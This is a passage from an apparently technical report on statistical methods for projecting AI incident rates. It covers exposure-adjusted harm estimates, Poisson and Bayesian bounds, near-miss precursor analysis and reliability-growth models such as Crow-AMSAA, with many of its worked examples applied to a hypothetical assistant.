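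| | January 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| US weekly chatbot users | 34 million | 165 million | 243 million |
| Relevant conversations a week (0.15%) | 51,000 | 248,000 | 365,000 |
| Assumed share with a bad response | 60% | 60% | 8% |
| Harmful conversations a week | 31,000 | 149,000 | 29,000 |

With the annual totals given earlier (2.4 million and 4 million harmful conversations, out of 4 million and 12 million relevant ones), the change in harm per exposure is

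(4 / 2.4) / (12 / 4) = 1.67 / 3 ≈ 0.56

The paper reports 0.55 but prints the fraction upside down, as 3/1.7 instead of 1.7/3. Harm per exposure fell by nearly half while total harm grew by two-thirds.

The annual totals don't show a sharp change during 2025. About 80% of that year's harmful conversations occurred in the first seven months, and by December the weekly number was slightly below its level in January 2024. An analyst who projected 2026 from the 2025 average would assume that a third of relevant conversations are harmful. Using December's rate of 8% would make the projection about a quarter as high. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and reversal within a period.

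The 0.15% figure has a large effect on the totals but almost none on the rate. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses, so doubling the figure would double both exposure and harm and leave their ratio unchanged. It is still a weak basis for the totals, because OpenAI published it as an initial estimate in October 2025 and the researchers applied it to every week since January 2024 and to other companies' chatbots. It also covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, whereas the monitoring question includes anyone seeking support over suicidal thoughts.

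The fall in the rate depends almost entirely on the assumed shares of bad responses, which are the weakest inputs. They draw on OpenAI's tests, which used conversations chosen because they were likely to produce bad responses. OpenAI warns that the error rates from these tests are "not representative of average production traffic". If the true shares were all ten times lower, the rate would still have fallen to 0.56 of its earlier level, but the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000 instead of 2.4 million and 4 million.

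The assumed drop from 20% to 8% has independent support, since it is a 60% reduction, close to the 65% that OpenAI estimates for real use. The earlier drop from 60% to 20%, which coincides with GPT-5 replacing GPT-4o as the default model, is harder to support. When clinicians compared responses to difficult conversations about self-harm, the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. That would make GPT-4o about twice as bad as the updated model, whereas the assumed shares make it seven and a half times as bad. If GPT-4o's share were about 17% and the other assumptions stayed the same, harm per exposure would have fallen by only about 15%.

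The matching entries in the AI Incident Database cannot confirm the trend. The two entries for 2024 described two people. The 12 for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because two of them described whole groups of users or chatbots. Dividing these counts by exposure would make the rate appear to have risen more than a thousandfold.

The researchers also estimated how uncertain their classification was. They gave each harm estimate an uncertainty factor of two, meaning the true value probably lay between half and double the estimate, and each exposure estimate a factor of 1.5. They then drew many possible values for all four estimates by computer and checked whether exposure and harm per exposure had risen or fallen. The weights were 58.6% for "mitigating" (more exposure, less harm per exposure), 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating" (harm per exposure rising,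 with exposure steady or rising).

With these inputs, harm per exposure falls in about 82% of the draws and rises in about 14%. The method then moves weight to "unclassifiable" because the draws disagree about the direction, so the 58.6% is not the probability that the rate fell. The method also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the harm estimate was built from the exposure estimate and shares its errors. The most important uncertainty here is in the shares of bad responses, and the factor of two was only a rough guess.

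### Comparing incidents with usage across the industry

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of deaths per mile. They found no public data to calculate an absolute rate from, so they asked whether incidents were growing more slowly than usage. They built an index of each for 2023 to 2025 by setting every data series to 1 in its base year and averaging the series.

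The incident index combines AI Incident Database entries, lawsuits, and safety reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, which cover banned accounts and reports of child exploitation material. The usage index combines Gemini and ChatGPT users, ChatGPT messages, tokens processed across the industry, and business spending on model access. Spending gets double weight to balance the consumer data.

From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting level and the usage index to 19.3 times, or annual growth of roughly 100% and 350%. The ratio of incidents to usage fell to 19.6% of its starting value.

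To test whether the result depended on one source, the researchers removed each series in turn, then each possible pair, whether both came from the same index or one came from each. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, so only company disclosures remained, with little data for 2023. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on one series, but it can't rule out a bias that affects many of them, such as a decline in the share of incidents that reach the news or the courts.

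The size of the fall depends heavily on which data series are used. AI Incident Database entries roughly doubled while business spending grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar fell by 91% in two years. In the only comparison within one company, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. Even that comparison is uncertain, because a company that invests more in detection will find more violations.

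Trout and colleagues describe the incident index as weak because it mixes actual harm with misuse that companies prevented and with allegations in lawsuits. Token counts may exaggerate growth in usage, since reasoning models can use far more tokens for a small gain in performance. The indices also reflect mostly consumer use, although the report mainly concerns businesses and agents. Three annual points are too few to establish a statistical trend. The researchers conclude only that usage is growing substantially faster than incidents.

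That conclusion cannot supply the rate in a lifetime projection, because an index has no units, and multiplying it by a forecast of conversations would not give a number of incidents. The conclusion also describes the whole industry, including newer and possibly safer models that replaced older ones. A single model could keep the same incident rate throughout its life while the industry's average fell.

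### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model has no complete usage log, because people run, modify and share their own copies. An analyst has to guess exposure from public signs of interest.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* does this for deepfake tools using stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can star projects they like. It counts the stars of eight popular deepfake projects and halves each star's weight every 24 months to allow for tools going out of use. A thousand stars gained two years ago would count as 500, and a thousand gained four years ago as 250.

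They used the result as the exposure in a regression of 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, which also adjusted for public interest, measured by Google searches. Incidents rose faster than the exposure index, and the increase appeared to be accelerating, although the evidence for that was borderline (p = 0.055). In a separate analysis, they found a lasting shift to a higher level in March 2022, whether the weight of a star halved every 6, 12 or 24 months.

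This consistency doesn't show that stars measure use. People can star a project without ever running it, or make thousands of deepfakes without starring it. The researchers also rescaled their index to run from 10 to 100, so its highest value is ten times its lowest however much use grew. If use grew a hundredfold, the index would miss most of that growth, and a constant incident rate would appear to rise. The researchers interpret their results as reports relative to the availability of tools, not as risk per use.

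Download counts would have similar problems, since one download might serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers. The deployment lifetime is uncertain too, because a developer cannot withdraw copies that other people already hold. An analyst may therefore have to project harm under several assumed levels of use. If the plausible levels differ by more than a factor of 100, the analyst would give no estimate under the tiers Mengesha and colleagues propose.

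## Estimating a rate from few incidents or none

Even if the assistant's record of eight incidents is complete, the incidents were independent and the rate stays constant, the projection can be far off, because a count as small as eight can differ substantially from the true average by chance. Eight or more incidents would occur 13% of the time if the true average were five per 100 million conversations, and eight or fewer would occur 16% of the time if it were twelve.

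### Exact limits for a small count

The exact Poisson interval contains the averages that are reasonably compatible with a count. For the assistant, the lower 95% limit is the average at which eight or more incidents would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the average at which eight or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. For any count n above zero, the limits are

Lower limit = ½ χ²(0.025, 2n)

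Upper limit = ½ χ²(0.975, 2n + 2)

Here χ²(p, k) is the value that a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom falls below with probability p. Any spreadsheet can calculate it. For eight incidents, the limits are 3.5 and 15.8. The assistant's planned lifetime is 20 times its exposure so far, so the expected lifetime total is between about 69 and 315, with a central estimate of 160.

Other counts from the same 100 million conversations would give these ranges:

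| Incidents so far | 95% limits for the average | Projected lifetime total | 95% limits for the total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 20 | 0.5 to 111 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 60 | 12 to 175 |
| 8 | 3.5 to 15.8 | 160 | 69 to 315 |
| 30 | 20.2 to 42.8 | 600 | 405 to 857 |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 2,000 | 1,627 to 2,433 |

A common shortcut calculates the range as the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root. For eight incidents this gives 2.5 to 13.5, which is too low at both ends, and for zero incidents it gives zero to zero. If one flaw or attacker caused several of the eight incidents, even the exact range would be too narrow.

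### The rule of three

None of the eight incidents was severe. Simple scaling would therefore project no severe incidents over the whole lifetime, which is far too confident. If the expected number of severe incidents so far is μ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−μ). The 95% upper limit is the value of μ that makes this chance 5%:

e^(−μ) = 0.05, so μ = −ln 0.05 = 2.996

Under the rule of three, if no event has occurred over some amount of exposure, the average could plausibly be as high as three events for the same amount of exposure. An assistant with no severe incidents in its first 100 million conversations could therefore have a rate as high as three per 100 million, or 60 in 2 billion. The 60 is an upper limit rather than a forecast, because an assistant with that rate would have had about a 5% chance of no severe incidents so far.

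The multiplier is 4.6 for 99% confidence and 0.7 for 50%. To show with 95% confidence that the expected lifetime total is below one severe incident, the developer would need 6 billion conversations without one, three times as many as the assistant will ever have.

### Adding what the analyst already believes

An analyst usually knows something about the incident rate before the first incident, for example from how an earlier model behaved. The analyst can use Bayesian statistics to combine this knowledge with the new model's incident record. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) set out the calculation for a Poisson process in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

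The analyst first describes the unknown rate λ with a gamma distribution, called the prior, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) and whose average is a/b. The number a works like a count of incidents already seen, and b like the exposure in which they occurred.

If the rate is λ, the probability of seeing x incidents in exposure t is proportional to λ^x e^(−λt). Multiplying this by the prior gives λ^(a+x−1) e^(−(b+t)λ), which has the form of another gamma distribution. To get this updated distribution, called the posterior, we add the number of new incidents to a and the new exposure to b.

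To predict the number of incidents Y in a future exposure m, the analyst averages the Poisson probabilities over the posterior. With A = a + x and B = b + t, the result is a negative binomial distribution:

P(Y = y) = [Γ(A + y) / (Γ(A) y!)] × (B / (B + m))^A × (m / (B + m))^y

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The average of Y is Am/B and its variance is (Am/B)(1 + m/B).

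Suppose an earlier model had two incidents in 20 million conversations. With exposure measured in millions of conversations, the prior is a = 2 and b = 20, and adding the assistant's record gives A = 10 and B = 120. The expected number of incidents in the remaining 1,900 million conversations is 158, with a 95% prediction interval of about 74 to 274. The standard deviation is 52, but would be about 13 if the incident rate were known exactly.

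With eight incidents, the choice of prior makes little difference. With none, it can dominate the answer. Two standard priors for an analyst with no earlier model to draw on are the flat prior (a = 1, b = 0), which treats all rates as equally likely, and the Jeffreys prior (a = ½, b = 0), which leans towards low rates:

| Prior | Expected future incidents, given 8 so far | Expected future severe incidents, given 0 so far | Chance of no future severe incident |
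|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flat | 171 | 19 | 5% |
| Jeffreys | 162 | 9.5 | 22% |

Switching priors changes the projection by about 5% when there are eight incidents and halves it when there are none. A prior based on an earlier model with one severe incident in 900 million conversations would reduce the expected number of severe incidents to 1.9. Littlewood and Strigini point out that setting both a and b to zero, which might seem the most neutral choice, fails when the count is zero. The posterior is then not a valid probability distribution and cannot be used for prediction.

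One response is to use many priors and report the range of answers. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models. The method estimates the chance that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure, weighting each kind of task by how often users request it. It assumes that every task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. It excludes agents that carry memory or tool results between tasks, because a mistake in one task can then cause failures in later ones.

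### Assuming only part of a prior

A gamma prior assigns a probability to every range of possible rates, but the evidence may support only one statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the rate is below one per billion". Conservative Bayesian inference uses the most pessimistic result from among all the priors that agree with that statement.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, developed the method for systems that respond to separate demands, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that the probability of failure per demand is at most y. The most pessimistic prior puts probability 1 − x exactly at y and the remaining x on certain failure. The chance that the next demand fails is then at most

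x + y − xy

An expert who is 99% confident in a failure probability of 0.0005 can therefore claim only a probability of 0.0105, which is about 21 times as high and comes almost entirely from the 1% of doubt.

Experience without failures soon lowers the bound. A system certain to fail would have failed on its first demand, so the most pessimistic prior must now assign the 1% to a failure probability low enough that the system could have run without failing. After 50 demands without failure the bound is 0.00057, and after 1,000 it is 0.000504. It never drops below 0.0005, because the expert has given no reason to believe the failure probability is any lower. If the expert also believed there was a 50% chance that the system had no relevant faults, the bound after 1,000 demands would be 0.00019.

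Each conversation with the assistant can count as a demand. Suppose the developer was 90% confident before release that severe incidents would occur at most once per billion conversations. After 100 million conversations without one, the most pessimistic expected number of severe incidents in the remaining 1.9 billion is 2.6. It is 7.2 if the developer's prior confidence was 50%, and 23 if it was 10%. The chance of having no severe incidents over the model's lifetime needs a separate calculation because, as Bishop and colleagues warn, the most pessimistic prior for one question is generally not the most pessimistic for another.

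An analyst who can justify more details of the prior gets a less pessimistic answer. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the description of the prior becomes complete. But the method cannot protect against a mistaken starting belief. If the developer's 90% should have been 10%, the figure of 2.6 is nearly nine times too low. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where safety assessments made before operation failed badly.

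### Why experience cannot prove a very low rate

Littlewood and Strigini asked how much a long run without failures can show. With the flat prior, if a system has worked for a period t₀ without failing, the chance that it works for a further period t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of a second clean period as long as the first is therefore 50%. For the assistant, there is a 50% chance that the next 100 million conversations include no severe incident and a 5% chance that all 1.9 billion remaining conversations include none.

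Littlewood and Strigini's main example was the requirement that critical systems in airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To have a 50% chance of running for another billion hours, a system must already have run for a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without failure. The requirement is still not excessive, since they note that it corresponds to a chance of about 10% that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has at least one such failure in 30 years.

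Suppose we use a stronger prior to make up for the missing experience. A system has passed a 1,000-hour test and needs a 50% chance of running for a million hours. One prior that gives this result has a = 0.11 and b = 837, but it implies a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test begins. The test adds only four percentage points, so nearly all the confidence has to come from something other than the test.

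A developer's track record provides only limited evidence about its next model. If n earlier products all met the requirement and the analyst knows nothing else, the chance that the next one also meets it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successful models, the sixth would still have a one-in-seven chance of failing to meet the requirement. Even this estimate assumes that the new model is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products.

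AI models accumulate use much faster than aircraft, but they also have more use ahead of them. A service with ten times as many conversations so far has ten times as much evidence and, if its lifetime total grows in proportion, ten times as many conversations still to come. The chance of no future incidents depends only on the ratio of past to future conversations.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier argument and deny that they ever proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove. Faster computers have made much longer simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt shifts to whether the test setup is sound and whether the program that judges the results recognises every failure.

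Regulators certify aircraft despite this problem. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest a justification. An aircraft type may make only about 1,000 test flights before making hundreds of millions in service. But regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. Safe operation in that period then supports confidence in the next one, with a larger fleet. The argument also requires confidence above about 90% that the software has no dangerous faults at all, which few people would claim for a general-purpose AI model.

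Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose a similar approach to rolling out new kinds of system. If the assistant's developer let total exposure grow by 10% at a time, the flat prior would give each step a 91% chance of passing without a severe incident. Growing in steps would leave the chance of reaching 2 billion conversations without one at 5%, but it would let the developer stop after the first severe incident, possibly before most of the planned exposure had occurred.

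### How many miles driverless cars need

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is the probability of completing a mile without a death, the number of death-free miles needed for confidence C is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher than some very low rate takes about 3 divided by that rate in miles driven without a death. For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

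That result assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the researchers would need about 96 deaths, since (1.96/0.2)² = 96, and observing that many would take 8.8 billion miles. The assistant's developer would likewise need about 96 incidents to estimate the incident rate as precisely. At the current rate, that would take 1.2 billion conversations, or 60% of the planned lifetime.

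Showing that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers takes even longer if the difference is modest. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars caused 20% fewer deaths, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement would need 11 billion miles of driving, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so detecting a 20% reduction in injuries would take 161 million miles.

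A strong prior can reduce these distances. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied conservative Bayesian inference to the 275-million-mile example in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. If the assessor starts out 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, they need 69 million death-free miles to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If they start out only 10% confident, they need 476 million.

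Zhao and colleagues also extended the method to records that include failures, and a single death greatly increased the number of miles needed. To support a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, conservative inference requires 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. It requires so many because the method allows for cars with as few as one death per 10¹⁵ miles. A death would be almost impossible for such a car, so in the most pessimistic case even one is strong evidence that the car is not that safe.

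Driverless cars have since travelled far enough for useful comparisons of injuries. In 2024, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re reported two bodily injury claims in 25.3 million driverless miles, against about 26 expected from human drivers. The exact 95% limits for a count of two are 0.24 and 7.2, so Waymo's claim rate was plausibly no more than 28% of the human rate. By January 2025, Waymo had covered 56.7 million miles, enough for its researchers to compare particular kinds of crash. They found that Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did, with a 95% interval of 87% to 99%.

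These studies needed far fewer than 161 million miles because the differences were much larger than 20%. Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 16 million miles for a 50% reduction in injuries. Kalra and Paddock also cite an estimate that people fail to report 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes, so the human benchmark is uncertain too.

Deaths remain harder to compare. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that automated cars drove 187 million miles in the US in 2025. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would cause about two deaths over that distance. Even if the cars had caused no deaths, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 13% chance of doing the same.

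### What near misses can add

Near misses are often common enough to count even when severe incidents are too rare. If the ratio of severe incidents to near misses is stable, an analyst can estimate the number of severe incidents by multiplying the number of near misses by that ratio.

Suppose an earlier model had four severe incidents and 400 near misses, which is one severe incident per 100 near misses. The assistant has had 150 near misses in its first 100 million conversations. At the same ratio, we would expect 1.5 severe incidents so far and 28.5 in the remaining 1.9 billion conversations. The assistant's record of no severe incidents is consistent with this estimate, since there would be none 22% of the time when the expected number is 1.5.

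The projection is still rough because the ratio is based on only four severe incidents. The exact limits for a count of four are 1.1 and 10.2, which give a range of about 8 to 73 future severe incidents. The upper end is no better than the 57 that the rule of three gives for the same period, but the near misses improve the lower end because they suggest that zero is too optimistic.

This assumes the ratio is the same for both models. If the developer added a confirmation prompt before the assistant deletes files, some harmful deletions would become near misses, so near misses would rise while harm fell. Giving agents permission to act without confirmation would do the opposite. The ratio would also change if people became more or less willing to report near misses, even if the danger stayed the same.

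Nuclear regulators avoid a fixed ratio by assessing each event separately. For an event such as a failed pump, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme uses a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, damaging the reactor core. An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. In 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The commission put the chance of core damage at about six in a thousand.

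Adding up these probabilities gives an expected number of accidents even if none has happened. Suppose the assistant nearly destroyed a company's data 12 times. Ten times, a permission check that fails once in 100 attempts blocked the deletion. Twice, an employee happened to be watching, and the chance that nobody would have intervened was 20%. The expected number of severe incidents is

10 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.20 = 0.5

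At that rate, the remaining 1.9 billion conversations would produce 9.5 severe incidents. The two lucky escapes account for 80% of that total, which a simple count of 12 near misses would not show.

Estimating what would have happened without an intervention is difficult. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses software that monitors a driverless car and intervenes when it detects danger. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have been unnecessary. Investigators have to use the logs to reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked, often by simulation, and the answer depends on the simulation. The logs also have to record what kind of failure occurred, because a missed danger and a false alarm have different consequences. Salako and Muhammad found that records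 without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

In 1931, the American insurance engineer Herbert Heinrich proposed a fixed ratio for workplace accidents, with 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury for every major injury. Critics objected that the ratio varies between industries and that severe accidents often have different causes from minor ones, so preventing small accidents may do little to prevent disasters. BP's refinery in Texas City had a good record on ordinary workplace injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005.

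The same objection applies to AI models. Cases in which an agent almost deleted a database are useful evidence of how often agents will delete one, but weak evidence of how often the same model will help someone plan an attack.

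## Crow-AMSAA and other models of a changing incident rate

The projection of 160 lifetime incidents assumes that the assistant's incident rate never changes. But developers fix faults after incidents, and the gaps between the assistant's incidents have lengthened, which hints that its rate is falling. Engineers call a falling failure rate reliability growth. An analyst can fit a growth model's curve to past failures and extend it to estimate future ones.

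### Duane's line and Crow's model

In 1962 the American engineer J. T. Duane published failure records for machines under development. SaRS, the British Safety and Reliability Society, says the records covered five types of system, including hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine. ReliaSoft's *Duane Model* explains that Duane plotted the average time between failures against total operating time on logarithmic axes, and that the points followed a straight line. This means that the total number of failures is proportional to a power of the operating time. If the power is 0.5, for example, quadrupling the operating time only doubles the number of failures.

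The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) suggests that the gains shrink over time because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and fixing them helps most.

Duane's line left no room for luck. In 1974 Larry Crow turned it into a statistical model by treating the line as the average of a Poisson process with a changing rate. The US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) popularised the result, which became the standard growth model in American defence procurement. In the Crow-AMSAA model,

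Expected incidents by exposure t = λt^β

Incident rate at exposure t = λβt^(β−1)

The incident rate falls over time if the growth parameter β is below 1, stays constant if β equals 1, and rises if β is above 1. The other parameter, λ, sets the scale.

### Fitting the model to eight incidents

Suppose n incidents occur at exposures t₁ to tₙ during a fixed observation period T. The estimates are

β = n / Σ ln(T/tᵢ)

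λ = n / T^β

Earlier incidents add more to the sum, so a record with many early incidents gives a low β. For the assistant, the incident at 3 million conversations adds 3.51 and the one at 95 million adds 0.05. The sum is 11.22, so β is 8/11.22, or about 0.71, and λ is about 0.30. The estimated rate at 100 million conversations is 0.057 per million, compared with an average of 0.08 so far.

The expected total by 2 billion conversations is

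8 × (2,000/100)^0.713 ≈ 68

That leaves about 60 more incidents, compared with 152 at a constant rate. This projection also assumes that the improvement continues for the rest of the assistant's life. ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* notes that if improvements stop, the model assumes failures continue at the latest rate. At the assistant's latest rate of 0.057 per million, it would have another 108 incidents, for a total of 116.

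Eight incidents say little about β. Crow's 95% interval, which ReliaWiki's *Crow-AMSAA Confidence Bounds* describes, uses the chi-squared distribution. For the estimate above, the limits are

Lower limit = β χ²(0.025, 2n) / 2n

Upper limit = β χ²(0.975, 2n) / 2n

This gives a range for β of 0.31 to 1.29, and the projected total runs from about 20 to 376. The range for β includes 1, so the assistant may not have improved at all. If the rate were constant, chance alone would produce an estimate of 0.71 or lower 13% of the time.

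The range of 20 to 376 is also based on assuming that the eight incidents so far are exactly the number expected in 100 million conversations. Allowing for chance in that count would widen the range somewhat, but uncertainty in β accounts for about four-fifths of the combined uncertainty (measured as the variance of the logarithm of the total).

Even the choice of formula matters with so few incidents. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, corrects a bias in β by replacing n with n − 1. With this correction, the assistant's β becomes 0.62 and its projected total drops from 68 to 52. In NIST's example, a 1,500-hour test with ten failures gives an estimate of 310 hours between failures at the end of the test, with an 80% interval of 158 to 549 hours.

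A goodness-of-fit test checks whether the incidents fall roughly where the curve would place them. The Cramér-von Mises test uses

C² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(tᵢ/T)^b − (2i − 1)/(2n)]²

where b is the bias-corrected β. A large C² means a poor fit. For the assistant C² is 0.015, far below ReliaSoft's 5% critical value of 0.210 for eight failures. The test does sometimes reject the model, as it does for turbine engine data in JMP's *Crow AMSAA* (2026), a statistical software manual. But a constant rate passes a similar test on the assistant's record, with a C² of 0.14 against a critical value of about 0.46. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the rate is falling.

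### When the clock starts and what it counts

Early incidents influence the projection so strongly that a small change to the record can substantially change the result. If the developer had never learned of the incident at 3 million conversations, β would be 0.91 and the projected total would be 106 instead of 68.

The starting point matters just as much. Suppose the developer had run 20 million test conversations before release without an incident and counted them as exposure. The same eight incidents would then fall between 23 and 115 million conversations, and β would be 1.18, indicating a rising incident rate instead of a falling one. The projection for 2 billion public conversations would rise to 221.

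Calendar time is even more misleading for a service that is growing. In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) suggest measuring an AI system's age in cycles of use or calls to the algorithm instead. Suppose the assistant took 90 days to reach 100 million conversations and its cumulative use grew with the square of time. The first incident would have happened on day 16 and the last on day 88. Because time grows with the square root of use, measuring in days halves every logarithm in the sum and doubles β to about 1.43. The assistant would appear to be getting more dangerous even as its incident rate per conversation fell.

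The two fits still give the same total if use keeps growing in the same way. The assistant would reach 2 billion conversations on day 402, and both fits would project 68 incidents by then. But if daily use levelled off on day 90, the assistant would not reach 2 billion conversations until day 945. The calendar fit would project about 229 incidents by that day, while the fit by conversations would still project 68.

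### Updates, system prompts and filters

The power law models how the failure rate of one system changes as engineers steadily find and fix its faults. The US Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011) derives it from a test in which the failure rate is constant between modifications to the machine and changes at each one. After many small improvements, the steps look like a smooth curve. The handbook applies the model only within a single test phase and warns that it will not fit if fixes cause large jumps in reliability.

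The developer of an AI model often makes larger and less regular changes. It may replace the model with a new version, rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation), or add a filter that blocks certain requests and answers. Any of these can change the incident rate abruptly. An update can also raise the rate, for example by giving the model access to new tools. If the developer changes nothing, no find-and-fix process can explain a fall in the rate. An apparent fall might instead come from reporting delay, which hides the latest incidents.

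Suppose a more dangerous service has 40 incidents in its first 80 million conversations, or 0.5 per million. A new filter cuts the rate to 0.1 per million, and two incidents follow in the next 20 million conversations. If the incidents are evenly spread within each period, a single Crow-AMSAA curve fitted to all 42 has a β of 0.86 and projects about 550 incidents by 2 billion conversations. If the filter keeps working equally well, the expected total is 232. The fit test would not detect the poor fit, because C² is about 0.12, below the critical value of about 0.22.

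A piecewise fit avoids this by estimating a separate rate or curve for each version of the service, but each piece then has fewer incidents to fit. In this example, only the two incidents after the filter provide evidence about the new rate, and the 95% limits for the lifetime total are about 65 and 728.

The assistant has the same problem on a smaller scale. If its developer had added a filter after 50 million conversations, there would be five incidents before the filter and three after it. The exact 95% confidence limits for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one are 0.09 and 3.1, so the incident rate could have fallen by about nine-tenths or tripled.

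Pan and colleagues recommend treating every retraining, policy change or tighter control as a repair and recording which version was running at each incident. An analyst can then include the version as a variable in one model instead of fitting a separate model to each version's incidents. This helps when versions share most of their faults, but the analyst must assume how much they share.

### Projecting the effect of planned fixes

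Sometimes the developer knows what caused the incidents and plans to fix several faults at once. A curve fitted to past incidents cannot account for the resulting drop in the incident rate. CSIAC's *Handbook of Software Reliability and Security Testing Part 2* (2013), from a US defence information centre, advises against extrapolating a growth curve when such changes make it fit poorly, and recommends a projection model based on explicit assumptions about the fixes.

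ReliaWiki's *Crow Extended* describes one such model. It separates faults that the developer will leave alone from faults that it will fix. Each fix has an effectiveness factor d, the fraction of that fault's failures that it removes. If all the fixes happen at the end of the observation period and are equally effective, the projected rate is

r = N_A/T + (1 − d) N_B/T + d h

N_A is the number of incidents from faults that will stay, and N_B is the number from faults that the developer will fix. The last term allows for fixable faults that have not caused an incident yet. The rate h at which new ones appear comes from a Crow-AMSAA fit to the first incident from each fault:

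h = (M/T) × (M − 1) / Σ ln(T/Xᵢ)

Here M is the number of different fixable faults seen so far, and Xᵢ is the exposure at which fault i first caused an incident.

Suppose two of the assistant's eight incidents came from a behaviour that the developer will not change. The other six came from four faults, which first appeared after 3, 8, 15 and 55 million conversations. The developer now fixes all four. With h at 0.014 per million and d at 0.7, the projected rate is

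0.020 + 0.3 × 0.060 + 0.7 × 0.014 ≈ 0.048 per million

That gives about 91 further incidents, compared with 152 without the fixes. Ignoring the faults not yet seen would give 72, which is too optimistic.

The value of 0.7 is an average from past engineering projects. ReliaWiki suggests 0.4 or less for a more cautious estimate. At 0.4, the assistant would have about 117 further incidents. The National Research Council warns that effectiveness factors are subjective, which limits how much a projection based on them can prove. They are probably harder to judge for a language model than for a machine. Replacing a cracked seal removes a known cause of failure, but a model trained to refuse one dangerous request may still answer a reworded version. A fix can also create new faults, which the effectiveness factor does not include.

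### Models with and without a final total

The power law is only one possible curve. In some growth models, incidents continue for as long as people use the system, while in others the total approaches a limit because engineers eventually remove every fault.

| Model | Expected incidents by exposure t | Is the eventual total finite? | Assistant's total by 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Constant rate | λt | No | 160 |
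| Crow-AMSAA | λt^β | No | 68 |
| Musa-Okumoto | (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt) | No | 22 |
| Goel-Okumoto | a(1 − e^(−bt)) | Yes, a | 11 |
| Gompertz | a(c^(k^t) − c), with c and k between 0 and 1 | Yes, a(1 − c) | Not fitted |
| Monotone spline | A sum of rising curves fitted to the record | It gives no total beyond the record | None |

The Goel-Okumoto model assumes that the system starts with a limited number of faults, all equally likely to surface, and that engineers remove each one permanently. Fitted to the assistant's record, it implies about 10.8 incidents in total, so fewer than three are still to come. The Musa-Okumoto model assumes that the rate falls by a constant percentage with each expected incident, about 17% for the assistant. It predicts 14 more incidents by 2 billion conversations, and the count keeps rising slowly after that. The Gompertz curve can fit a rate that rises and then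 falls, but it has three parameters, too many to estimate from eight incidents.

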